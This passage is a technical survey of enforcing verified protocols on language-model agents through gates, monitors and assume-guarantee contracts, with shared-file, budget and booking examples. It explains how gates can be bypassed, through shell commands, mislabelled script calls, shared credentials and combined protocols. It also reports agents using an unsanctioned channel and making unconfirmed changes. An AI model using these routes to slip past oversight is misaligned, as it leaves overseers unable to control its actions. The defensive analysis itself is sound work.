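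More recent tools support variable numbers of participants in mainstream programming languages. *Efficient, Portable, Census-Polymorphic Choreographic Programming* (Bates, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) provides libraries for Haskell, Rust and TypeScript. A *choreography* is a single program for all participants, much like a ZipperGen workflow. Earlier systems required programmers to list every participant. Bates and colleagues make the list a parameter and use it to write programs such as a data store with one primary server and any number of backups. They prove deadlock-freedom for a core language built around two other features and demonstrate the variable lists through working code. Relying on the proof for every n would first require checking that it extends to these lists.

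ZipperGen's opaque actions and numbered roles look compatible, since session types have always left local computation to the programmer. Combining them would give one workflow with a guarantee that holds for every n. Nobody seems to have done this for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls verifying communication protocols between agents a tractable part of the problem, but finds no general method for verifying agent systems of arbitrary shape.

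Even the combined language would leave some problems open. In Deniélou and colleagues' system, n is fixed once a session begins, while agents on a platform come and go. Unresponsive agents are also a bigger problem in large groups. In the data store of Bates and colleagues, the primary server confirms a change only after every backup has acknowledged it. If 500 language-model agents replaced the backups, the client would wait for ever if even one of them never answered.

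These languages also guarantee orderly conversations, but two agents can still write to the same file during one. Ruling this out for every n requires a separate proof like the one about m + e. That proof could use the n reviewers' identical local programs as its template.

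## Keeping running agents inside the modelled protocol

A proof about a nondeterministic template covers real agents only while they stick to the actions the template permits. Instructions in a prompt make this likely, but a model can always depart from them. A *gate* is software outside the model that admits or rejects an agent's operations according to the protocol. With a gate, the assumption that agents stick to permitted actions depends on ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and test.

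### How a gate makes the assumption true

For each agent, the gate stores one state u of the template U. When the agent requests an operation, the gate checks whether the operation is in P(u), the set of actions permitted in u. If so, the gate carries out the operation and updates u to the state that U would reach. Otherwise, the gate returns an error and changes nothing. The gate also updates u whenever another agent's operation affects this agent.

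Suppose agents A and B both hold the file in the Shared state. A requests an upgrade, so the gate moves A to Exclusive and B to Invalid. If B then requests an upgrade, the gate rejects it, because an Invalid agent may only fetch. The gate will keep rejecting B's upgrade requests until B fetches, even if B repeats them or explains why they are urgent.

An agent behind such a gate fits the template U because we can pair its state with the gate's record, and the gate admits only operations that U could also take. The transfer result for nondeterministic templates therefore extends a safety proof for n copies of U to n agents behind gates, whatever their weights or prompts.

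This argument requires every operation on the shared resource to pass through the gate, because otherwise an agent could change the resource without changing the record. The argument also requires the gate to track both the protocol state and the list of allowed operations, because an operation that is harmless in one state can do damage in another.

The gate has to check a request and carry it out in a single step. If it confirms that B is in Shared, then admits A's upgrade before carrying out B's, A and B both become owners even though the gate checked both requests. A central gate can avoid this by finishing each request for a file before checking the next one for that file. A gate inside each agent's harness can't, because B's harness has no record of A's upgrade until the notice arrives.

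*Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor, notes that a monitor which can only release or refuse an operation enforces only safety properties. Such a monitor can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act, so liveness still needs timeouts, queues or assumptions about the agents.

### Every operation has to go through the gate

In Token Coherence, the process with four states is client software. Each agent has its own client, which keeps the agent's copy of the file, records its state and exchanges messages with the central service. Adapters connect the client to existing agent frameworks. Parakhin's adapter for LangGraph checks the agent's copy before each step of a workflow and passes any changes to the client afterwards. The adapter for CrewAI gives agents separate tools for reading and writing the file.

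The single-writer proof covers these clients. An agent that can also run shell commands might overwrite the file directly. The service would still list that agent as Invalid, so m + e would stay at 1 while two agents were writing. Parakhin assumes that all writes go through the service. In a real deployment, an engineer has to ensure this, for instance by storing the file where only the service's account may write. Removing the agent's file editor would not be enough, because the agent could still overwrite the file with a shell command or a script.

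Gates that check tool calls have a similar limitation. According to *Kairos*, they check only the actions an agent declares, so they can miss a script that changes twenty files if the agent starts it with a call labelled "run the tests". The monitor in Kairos instead sits on the host's input and output, and an isolation layer closes every other channel, so it doesn't matter which tool the agent uses.

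It's hard to be sure that a gate covers everything. *Governed MCP* (2026) builds one into an operating system's kernel. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gate. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, only 43 of which went through it, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. Ten of the other 16 only read metadata or touch no resource, but the remaining six are gaps the author still has to close.

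The gate must also attribute each operation to the right agent. If two agents use the same credentials, the gate treats them as one agent. A single upgrade then lets both write, while the record shows one owner.

Agents may also influence one another through channels the modelled protocol leaves out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents at OpenAI coordinated through an unsanctioned channel.

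Some proofs still hold when agents exchange unplanned messages. The single-writer proof holds as long as all file operations still go through the gate, because the messages can then only influence which permitted actions the agents choose, and the proof already allows every choice. But a proof that assumes agents keep information from one another, or fail independently, would no longer apply.

### Tools that depend on the protocol state

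Suppose an agent may deploy code only after a review. Its list of allowed operations must include both "request review" and "deploy", so a gate that checks only the list would let it deploy before the review. A gate that tracks the protocol's state allows "deploy" only after the review arrives.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that works this way. For each tool, the programmer specifies the protocol states in which it is legal and the state that follows. A refund agent, for example, starts with a single tool, which verifies the customer's identity. If that succeeds, the agent can propose a refund, which only a person can approve or reject. On each turn, the library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool, the library returns an error instead of running it. The library also turns off parallel tool calls, so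 each call starts from the state the previous one left.

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The gate for this test had two states, and it withheld the tools that change the database unless the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". To stress-test the rule, Sikaroudi made the customers impatient. When an agent first asked them to confirm a change, they replied with something like "just do it and stop asking", and they said yes only if it asked again.

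The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and all the tools at every turn. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and with GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. The gated agent made none with either model. When the customers were cooperative, Haiku followed the rule on all 50 tasks even without the gate, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. In the first Haiku run with impatient customers, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the database ended up as expected.

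The gated agent's zero was guaranteed, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the gate and the metric use the same test for a "yes". The useful evidence is that the standard agent broke the rule and that the gate made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead". The gated agent completed 105 of the 128 Haiku runs, against 112 for the standard agent, and 22 of the 50 GPT-4.1 tasks, against 20. Neither difference is statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard Haiku agent completed, the gated agent had handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals.

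The gate ensures that nothing changes unless the customer's latest message contains a yes, which is less than the policy requires. The gate would open for "Yes, but not that one" or for a yes to an unrelated question. The two states don't record which change the customer confirmed, so the agent could describe one change and make another. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button. Proving that customers confirm every change would require a template with a state for "the customer has confirmed change 17" and a gate that compares each requested change with the confirmed one.

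The library can also check variants of an agent. When a team extends a base agent, the library hides the extension's extra steps, compares the two protocols, and rejects the extension if it allows something the base protocol doesn't. An "instant refund" tool would fail this check because it leads to a refund without anyone's approval. In a population where every team adapts its own agents, this check can keep all the variants within one template, as long as the hidden steps don't touch anything shared.

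Each Concordat protocol covers one agent's session. A rule about a single session holds in 30,000 separate sessions because each has its own gate, but it does not cover how agents affect one another. Two agents could each have a customer's approval and try to book the same last seat. Sikaroudi leaves protocols for several agents to future work.

### Four ways of running a verified protocol

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that share locks and send one another messages. Each of the 48 tasks, such as writing a survey or building software, involved three to seven agents. For every task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol, and the model checker TLC searched it for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end. When TLC found a fault, Opus used the faulty run to repair the protocol. Thirty protocols passed on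 the first check, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs.

Some of the faults were hard to spot. In a survey-writing task with seven agents, TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. A data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. When a reviewer sent one researcher's section back for revision, the researcher asked the analyst for new figures, which never came. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer.

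Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks in four ways, using GPT-5 mini for the agents and doing 432 runs each way. Some runs included simulated faults. In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Runtime | What holds agents to the protocol | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Prompts contain the verified steps. A monitor rejects operations outside the protocol's list of locks, channels and message labels. | 8.8% | 81.5% |
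| Mediated | A separate program handles all locks and messages for the agents. | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Prompt only | Prompts contain instructions from the protocol. The software checks only that a requested tool exists. | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Chat only | Agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks. | 32.6% | 29.3% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but its agents met all their objectives in only about half as many runs as the monitored agents did. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, whereas monitored agents could try something else. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of strict enforcement from the effect of a protocol with too few branches. A mediator might do better if its protocol included steps for reporting a failed tool and releasing the lock.

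The gates mattered more with a weaker model. When Xia and colleagues switched to GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated runs, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The monitor also rejected more operations, 2,350 instead of 1,354.

These comparisons don't show whether verifying the protocol helped. Xia and colleagues therefore kept the monitor and compared two versions of the protocol for each of 15 tasks, one that had passed TLC's check and one that had failed it. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 19 of 135 runs (14.1%) with the protocols that passed and in 42 of 135 (31.1%) with those that failed. The 14.1% is higher than the monitor's 8.8% in the table, probably because protocols for easy tasks rarely fail verification, so these 15 tasks were mostly hard ones.

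One pair also shows why running a protocol a few times can't replace checking it. In the failed version, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a second agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, but none of the nine runs ended in deadlock. The agents did meet fewer objectives when faults occurred.

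### Why the monitor leaves deadlocks

TLC checks the full order of steps, but the monitor checks only whether each operation is on the agent's list. Suppose two agents both need locks A and B, and the verified protocol says to take A first. If agent 1 acquires A while agent 2 breaks the protocol by acquiring B first, the monitor admits both operations because they are on the agents' lists. The two agents then deadlock, like an old and a new version that take the locks in opposite orders.

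This monitor is equivalent to a template with a single state, in which every operation on the list is always permitted. The protocol that TLC verified has many states and permits fewer operations in each, so its proof doesn't cover agents constrained only by this monitor. Mutual exclusion still holds because the locks enforce it whatever order the operations come in. Xia and colleagues recorded no lock violations in the monitored runs, compared with 879 in the chat-only runs with GPT-5 mini.

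They suggest that the monitor keep a program counter for each agent to record the step it has reached. In the example, an agent would be at step 0 when it holds no locks, step 1 when it holds A, and step 2 when it holds both. The monitor would allow "acquire B" only at step 1, so it would reject agent 2's request.

Monitoring gets harder if two branches of a protocol begin with the same operation, because the monitor can't determine which branch the agent has taken. It then has to store all the steps the agent might have reached and admit an operation if at least one of those steps permits it. After each operation, it drops the possibilities that the operation rules out.

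A program counter would prevent circular waits caused by taking locks in the wrong order, but an agent could still stop while holding a lock, or repeat a rejected request for ever. Clear error messages make this less likely. Every tool result in Concordat ends with a list of the actions that are now allowed. When the monitor in *Kairos* refuses an operation, it notifies the agent so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the operation had happened.

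### From seven agents to any number

Neither Sikaroudi nor Xia and colleagues prove anything for every number of agents. TLC checked exactly the agents named in each task, so adding another agent would require a new check. By default, each channel could hold at most three waiting messages. Xia and colleagues repeated the check for five tasks with limits of five and seven messages. Four passed each time, and the fifth ran out of time at every limit, including the default of three.

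For locks, joining a gate to a proof for every n is easy. Number the locks, and let the gate reject any request for a lock that doesn't have a higher number than all the locks the agent already holds. Now suppose that k agents are waiting in a circle, where agent 1 waits for lock ℓ₁, which agent 2 holds, agent 2 waits for ℓ₂, which agent 3 holds, and so on round to agent 1. The gate admitted agent 2's request for ℓ₂ while it held ℓ₁, so ℓ₂ > ℓ₁. The same reasoning applies all the way round:

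ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓₖ < ℓ₁,

which is impossible. The total number of agents never comes into it, so the result holds for seven agents or 30,000. Like the numbered forks of the dining philosophers, this relies on a fixed order of locks, but the gate now enforces the order on agents that might ignore it.

Nine of the tasks in TraceFix involve only locks, and Opus's protocols for all nine passed at the first attempt. Xia and colleagues say that language models reliably reproduce the familiar rule of taking locks in alphabetical order. All the protocols that needed repairs involved messages, which the argument about numbered locks doesn't cover. For example, two agents deadlock if one holds lock 5 while waiting for a message from the other, and the other is waiting for lock 5.

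For the shared file, the proof about m + e already covers every n, so the central service can act as the gate by storing one of four states for each agent. The service must also handle agents that arrive during a run. If a new agent starts in Invalid, i rises by one and m + e stays the same, so the proof still holds. Starting it in Shared would also preserve the single-writer property, but would break the repaired protocol's stronger property that no agent is in Shared while another is in Exclusive or Modified.

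Even then, the stronger property would hold only for the service's record. Agents read their own copies without contacting the service, so an agent whose notice hasn't arrived can keep reading an old copy while another agent writes. To prevent this, the service would have to wait for every other client to confirm the notice before letting the writer begin, and the model would have to include the messages in transit. One unresponsive client could then hold up every write.

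Protocols that consist of messages need more work. *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) shows how to derive a separate monitor for each participant from a description of the whole conversation. It treats the participants as black boxes, which suits language models. In the paper's example, a server tells a client either to log in or to quit. If the client logs in, it sends a password to an authorisation service. If the client quits, the service would otherwise wait for a password that never comes, so the monitors forward the server's choice to the service.

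Van den Heuvel and colleagues prove that if each participant, together with its monitor, satisfies its part of the protocol, the whole network follows the protocol. They assume that a participant cannot keep working internally forever, is never ready to send and receive at the same time, and does nothing after it finishes. A harness could enforce these conditions for an agent by limiting the length of model calls, alternating between reading and sending, and ending the loop when the protocol ends.

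The monitors' response to errors is less suitable for large populations. When a monitor detects a wrong message, it replaces the participant with an error signal, which spreads to the others. One agent's wrong message could therefore stop thousands of agents. It would be better to reject the message and let the agent try again, but the theorem would need a new proof for monitors that do this.

The theorem is also limited to the participants named in the protocol. Deniélou and colleagues cover every n by deriving one general description that fits any numbered role, but their guarantee is for programs that pass a type checker, and a language model can't pass one. Joining the two results would require turning the general description into a monitor and proving that black boxes behind such monitors follow the protocol for every n. Bollig and colleagues name monitors derived from a workflow as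 future work for ZipperGen, whose workflows have a fixed number of participants. None of these papers provides the proof for every n.

### Checking that the code matches the model

A gate is software too, and it may not follow the template. Token Coherence may have such a mismatch. Its printed Upgrade action makes every other agent Invalid at once, but lazy invalidation, the setting Parakhin recommends as the default, does this only when the writer commits its changes. Until then, other agents' clients still list their copies as Shared, and the single-writer property depends on the service's lock, which the printed model doesn't include.

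To find mismatches, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) turns the written specifications of protocols such as MCP and A2A (which lets agents delegate tasks to one another) into TLA+ models and checks them against 11 security properties. One property is that credentials stop working when a session closes. If the model checker TLC finds a run that ends with a closed session and valid credentials, an adapter program translates each action of the run into a call to the real software, and a test checks whether the property fails there too. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 such tests on software for two protocols.

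The results are sorted by where the fault lies. The specification may allow the bad run, the software may permit a run that the specification forbids, or both may be at fault. The model may contain an assumption that the specification doesn't support, or the text may be too ambiguous to decide. For anyone relying on a proof, the most worrying case is software that permits what the specification forbids, because the proof is still correct but the agents aren't running the protocol it covers.

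A protocol that has passed its check has no counterexamples to replay, but an engineer can produce some by breaking the model on purpose. For instance, if Upgrade no longer makes the other agents Invalid, TLC will find a run in which A upgrades and then B does. The engineer can replay this run on the real service with lazy invalidation switched on, and have B request its upgrade before A commits. The service should refuse B's request, and if it doesn't, the software matches the broken model instead of the verified one.

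Engineers can also check in the opposite direction by running the gate's log through the template. The template must permit every operation the gate admitted, in the same order. This tests the gate under real conditions with a full-sized population, but it covers only the behaviour that occurred.

A proof about the gate's own code would be stronger than either test. In *Agenra* (2026), a compiled core with proofs in Lean checks each tool call before it runs. The proofs still depend on tools doing only what they declare, nobody tampering with the monitor, and all relevant writes and messages passing through a point that the model includes. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

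Combining protocols can let an operation bypass a gate. Zheng and Zhang built five models, each linking two protocols or two servers that use the same protocol, and 20 of the 21 properties they checked failed. For example, an operation that requires a user's consent under one protocol may go through another protocol that has no such rule, where a gate for the first protocol would not check it.

Their models contain only two or three agents, so a property that held in them could fail in a larger group. They were still testing real software when they published, and they are withholding details of some faults until developers have had time to respond. Their findings apply only to the versions of the specifications they studied. A match between a gate and its template likewise applies only to the versions checked, so engineers should repeat the replays and log checks whenever the gate, its adapters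 or the protocol changes.

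## Using contracts for agents that differ

A gate can hold every agent to one template, but agents with different jobs often need different rules. A template loose enough for both a purchasing agent and a research agent may be too loose to support a useful proof. An *assume-guarantee contract* gives each agent its own specification, a pair (A, G), where A is what the agent may assume about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees in return. For example, a purchasing agent may assume that its price list is up to date and guarantee that it never pays more than a supplier currently charges. If the list is out of date, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract.

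An agent meets its contract if each of its possible runs satisfies G or violates A. To prove a property φ of a whole system, engineers show three things:

1. Every agent meets its own contract (Aᵢ, Gᵢ).
2. For every agent i, the guarantees of the other agents and the shared components imply Aᵢ.
3. All the guarantees together imply φ.

Only the first condition concerns the agents themselves, and engineers can check it one agent at a time. If an operator replaces one agent's model, that agent needs a new check, but the other two conditions still hold.

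This rule works as it stands if the agents rely on one another in only one direction. Suppose a researcher guarantees that every figure has a source, an analyst assumes this and guarantees properly sourced tables, and a writer relies on the tables. We can work from the researcher to the writer, establishing each assumption before we use it. If the agents rely on one another in a circle, we can't do this because each agent's guarantee depends on an assumption we haven't yet established.

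### When each agent relies on the others

Suppose two agents share a bank account, and each guarantees never to overdraw it, assuming the other never does. If both overdraw it, both assumptions are false, so both have met their contracts. Contracts about whole runs therefore can't rule out an overdraft.

The solution is to state the contracts step by step. Each guarantee must hold at step 0, and if an agent's assumption has held through step k, its guarantee must hold through step k + 1. Then, by induction, no agent ever breaks its guarantee. If all the guarantees have held through step k, so have all the assumptions, because each agent assumes only that the others keep their guarantees. All the guarantees therefore hold through step k + 1. The argument works for any number of agents, even if they all differ.

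Circular reasoning, where each agent's contract assumes the other's guarantee, doesn't work for liveness. Suppose a coder guarantees that it will eventually send its tests if the reviewer eventually sends comments, and the reviewer guarantees that it will eventually send comments if the coder eventually sends tests. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. There is no first violation, because at every step either agent might still send something later.

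To repair this, one agent has to act first. If the coder sends its first tests unconditionally and each later message depends only on an earlier one, every message eventually arrives. More generally, it must be possible to order the promises so that each depends only on earlier ones and every chain of dependencies ends.

### One invariant for each kind of neighbourhood

Checking 30,000 separate contracts is still a lot of work. In *Parameterized Compositional Model Checking* (2016), Namjoshi and Trefler reduce it by looking at each process's neighbourhood, meaning the process, the shared data it uses and the other processes that use that data. Each process gets a *local invariant*, a statement about its own state and that shared data. The invariant must hold at the start. The process's own steps must preserve it, and so must its neighbours' steps as long as the neighbours' own invariants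 hold. By the same induction as before, all the invariants then always hold.

Processes with matching neighbourhoods can use the same invariant, so the number of checks depends on how many kinds of neighbourhood there are. This helps with the dining philosophers, who aren't fully symmetric because each shares forks only with its neighbours. Every philosopher still sits between two forks. Suppose each fork records whether it is free or which neighbour holds it, and philosophers can pick up only free forks. The local invariant is:

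if philosopher i is eating, both adjacent forks are marked as held by i.

Philosopher i starts eating only once it holds both forks, so its own steps preserve the invariant. A neighbour can't take a fork that i holds, so the neighbours' steps preserve it too. If two neighbours ate at the same time, the fork between them would have to be marked as held by both, which is impossible. This proves that no two neighbours ever eat at once, for tables of every size.

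Philosopher n picks up the forks in the opposite order to prevent deadlock, but needs no separate proof here because the argument does not depend on the order. A proof that did would have to cover at most four kinds of neighbourhood: one for philosopher n, one for each of the two philosophers next to it, and one for everyone else.

For rings of processes in general, no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds for every ring size. Namjoshi and Trefler show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a proof by local invariants exists. These results are compatible because a system can be safe even if no such proof exists. For some systems with a control process and many users, no algorithm can decide even whether a local proof exists.

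A local proof can also fail because the shared data leaves out something that the property depends on.

### A budget that holds for every n

Suppose any number of agents can share a budget of $10,000, and each agent's contract is "I spend at most $500". Twenty agents can spend at most $10,000, which is within the budget, but 21 can spend $10,500, and no test with 20 agents would reveal this problem.

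Lowering the limit only increases the number of agents needed to exceed the budget. If each agent may spend up to c dollars whatever the others do, n agents may spend nc dollars, which exceeds the $10,000 budget once n > 10,000/c. Dividing the budget equally would give each of 30,000 agents about 33 cents. It would also require knowing n in advance, because agents that join later would need a share of money that others may already have spent.

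A better contract uses a shared ledger, which grants money to agents and guarantees that the grants total at most $10,000. Each agent guarantees that it spends no more than the ledger has granted it. Let gᵢ be agent i's grant, sᵢ the amount it has spent, and T the sum of all grants.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grant d dollars to agent i | T + d ≤ 10,000 | gᵢ and T rise by d |
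| Agent i spends x dollars | sᵢ + x ≤ gᵢ | sᵢ rises by x |
| Agent i returns r dollars | r ≤ gᵢ − sᵢ | gᵢ and T fall by r |

Everything starts at zero. The conditions in the table keep sᵢ ≤ gᵢ for every agent and T ≤ 10,000, so at every step

s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ g₁ + … + gₙ = T ≤ 10,000.

This holds for every n, even when agents join during a run, because a new agent starts with g = s = 0. The agents can run different models and receive very different amounts. For instance, if three agents hold grants of $6,000, $3,000 and $500, a fourth that asks for $700 can get only $500. If the first agent finishes after spending $4,000, it can return $2,000 for others to use.

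The ledger's contract assumes that agents return only unspent money, and each agent's contract assumes that the ledger never cuts its grant below what it has already spent. This circular reasoning is sound because the property is a safety property and the contracts apply step by step.

But an engineer could easily break one of these assumptions by adding a timeout. Suppose the ledger has granted the whole $10,000, takes back $500 from an agent that has stopped responding, and grants that money to another agent. If the silent agent had already spent $400, total spending could reach $10,400. To reclaim a grant safely, the ledger must first block the agent's payments and then check how much the agent has spent.

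The $500 contract fails because it refers only to the agent's own spending, whereas the property is about total spending. To limit a shared quantity for every n, the contracts have to refer to that quantity or to something that tracks it, like the grants here. The same is true of shared memory, rate limits and a reviewer's time.

### ContrAgent

Engineers have started to write contracts for individual language-model agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. The agent's own calls can appear only in the guarantee, while the assumptions cover things like tool results, user input and other agents' actions.

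At each point in a run, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- **IDLE**: the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **FAIL**: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, but the assumption hasn't.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has failed beyond repair.

Suppose a contract allows refunds of at most $42, and only after an approval. If the agent has the approval and proposes a $50 refund, the verdict is FAIL, and ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs. A contract that requires a confirmation after each refund stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is missing, because the agent may still send it. If the session ends first, the verdict becomes FAIL. If a stricter contract required the confirmation to be the agent's next action, ContrAgent could enforce it by rejecting any other action.

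ContrAgent can also replay the log of a finished run, but its final verdict can differ from the one it gave during the run. Suppose the two agents that share a bank account both overdraw it, agent 1 at step 5 and agent 2 at step 6. During the run, agent 1 gets FAIL at step 5. In the replay, both agents get IDLE, because by the end each one's assumption has failed. The replay checks assumptions over the whole run, which is the reading that makes circular reasoning unsound. Anyone investigating several agents through their logs should therefore look for the first broken guarantee.

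Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains. The rules allow some tasks and forbid others. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

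With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while rules in the prompt blocked only 45%. But the agents completed only 68% of the allowed tasks, because stopping wrong actions with contracts doesn't make a model more capable.

Contracts can also miss violations. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded with 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of them. Nearly all the misses involved rules that the contracts didn't cover. Detection can also be late, because ContrAgent's method for updating its verdicts may detect a violation only some time after it has become unavoidable.

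On another benchmark, τ²-bench, the replays revealed violations that the usual scores don't count. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule. Most of these violations were minor, since 97–99% of its successful runs broke a rule against messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Not counting that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains in all four attempts with no violations.

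ContrAgent checks whether the contracts in its library can all hold at once, so it can find a conflict between a rule allowing at most five calls to a tool and one requiring more than seven. But it doesn't check that one agent's guarantees satisfy another agent's assumptions. It would accept a $500 spending limit for each of 21 agents, because each limit is consistent by itself. Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work.

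### Agent Contracts and shared token budgets

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) deals directly with shared resources. It describes a 2025 incident in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. In the paper's framework, a contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent can hand part of its budget to sub-agents, but the parts can't add up to more than the original budget.

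This rule for dividing budgets works like the ledger. If each agent's sub-budgets total no more than its own budget, then by induction the budgets at the lowest level total no more than the one at the top, however many agents there are. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule in 50 trials with three agents and a total of 100,000 tokens.

However, one of the agents had a budget of 40,000 tokens and used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan define their "conservation law" as a limit on what agents consume, but the result they report is about the budgets the agents were given. The software gets a model call's token count only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't stop one that is already over budget.

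With three agents, a reserve may cover such overruns. With 30,000 agents that each overran by 16,000 tokens, the total would be 480 million tokens over budget. To prevent this, the harness can count the input tokens before each call and cap the output. If the call can use at most m tokens in total, the harness should start it only when

tokens used so far + m ≤ the agent's budget.

No agent can then exceed its budget, so the proof for every n also applies to actual consumption. This requires the model provider to enforce the cap on all output, including any hidden reasoning tokens.

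Agents with contracts also used fewer tokens in a test where agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems. They used 3,461 tokens on average, compared with 34,606 for agents without contracts. Their success rate was 52.9% instead of 60.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. They could use up to 50,000 tokens, far more than they used on average, so most of the saving probably came from other differences, such as a limit of three rounds instead of six and regular reminders of the remaining budget.

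### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

A language model may not be able to meet a guarantee that must hold in every run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that safety guarantees for whole agent systems should be probabilistic, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and the environment is uncertain.

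Their example is a robot that checks on residents in a care home. One layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules, another checks whether conditions in the building are suitable, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption, so the probability that everything is safe is

P(plan is safe) × P(conditions are safe, given a safe plan) × P(movement is safe, given both).

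Without the conditional probabilities, we can still add up the chances of failure. If each layer meets its guarantee with probability 99%, the whole system is safe with probability at least 97%.

A guarantee can hold in every run even if the model is random. The ledger keeps spending within $10,000 whatever the agents choose, just as a proof about a nondeterministic template covers every permitted choice. Bensalem and colleagues also prefer guarantees without probabilities when these are achievable. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to justify when no gate can decide the question, such as whether a plan reflects what the user wanted or whether a sensor reading is correct.

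Their framework covers a single agent, but even a small chance of failure per agent makes at least one failure likely in a large population. Suppose each agent violates its contract with probability 0.1% during a job, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 agents, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For 30,000 agents, a violation is practically certain. Without assuming independence, we can only say that the probability is at most n × 0.1%. For 1,000 agents that limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. The next section covers violations that tend to happen together.

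To keep the chance of any violation among 1,000 agents below 1%, each agent's chance of a violation has to be about one in 100,000. For 30,000 agents, it has to be about one in three million. These figures assume that each agent does one job. If each does a hundred, the chance of a violation on each job would have to be a hundred times lower.

Probabilistic contracts are more useful for losses that add up than for locks, where one agent that writes without permission can ruin the file. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of overspending its grant, by at most $500. The expected overspending is then at most 1,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $500, even if the agents tend to overspend at the same time.

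This difference also matters for the "robust contracts" that Bensalem and colleagues propose, in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. The budget already works this way, because if one agent overspends by $50, the total exceeds $10,000 by at most $50. A small breach is much harder to define for language, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a suitable way to measure such differences.

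### No general framework yet

The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that provides a general compositional framework for systems of agents connected in arbitrary ways. Of the 38 studies it covers, two address multi-agent verification, and both combine the whole system into a single model, which contracts are meant to avoid. The survey lists contracts between agents as a research direction, with the unpredictable outputs of language models as an open challenge.

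The survey's systematic search ended on 29 May 2026, followed by a less formal search up to 30 August. A later check found 11 relevant records that the survey had missed, so the survey could have overlooked a framework. Two later papers don't change its conclusion. ContrAgent, which appeared in September, leaves composition across agents open. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which appeared in October, proposes a way to enforce contracts between a client and a hired agent, but develops it only for one agent under one contract. Two separate contracts with a limit of €2,000 each would still allow a total of €4,000 in spending.

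Namjoshi and Trefler's method already handles many kinds of network if someone can describe each process and its neighbourhood precisely. Language-model agents lack such a description. Because the general problem is undecidable, even a general framework would have to leave some systems undecided or rely on engineers to supply the invariants.

### Who establishes that an agent meets its contract

The rule for combining contracts assumes that each agent meets its own contract. Different parts of a contract may need different kinds of evidence, as the budget shows.

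| Part of the contract | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| Grants never exceed $10,000 in total. | A proof about the ledger, which is ordinary code. |
| No agent spends more than its grant. | A gate on payments. |
| Unspent money eventually becomes available again. | A deadline, after which the ledger blocks the agent's payments and reclaims the rest. |
| Every purchase is useful for the task. | Testing or human review. |

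Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will meet such a contract in every situation, but Ciliberto and colleagues show how to prove that each of its actions does. In their system, the agent must attach a formal proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the system can leave the hard part to the agent without having to trust it.

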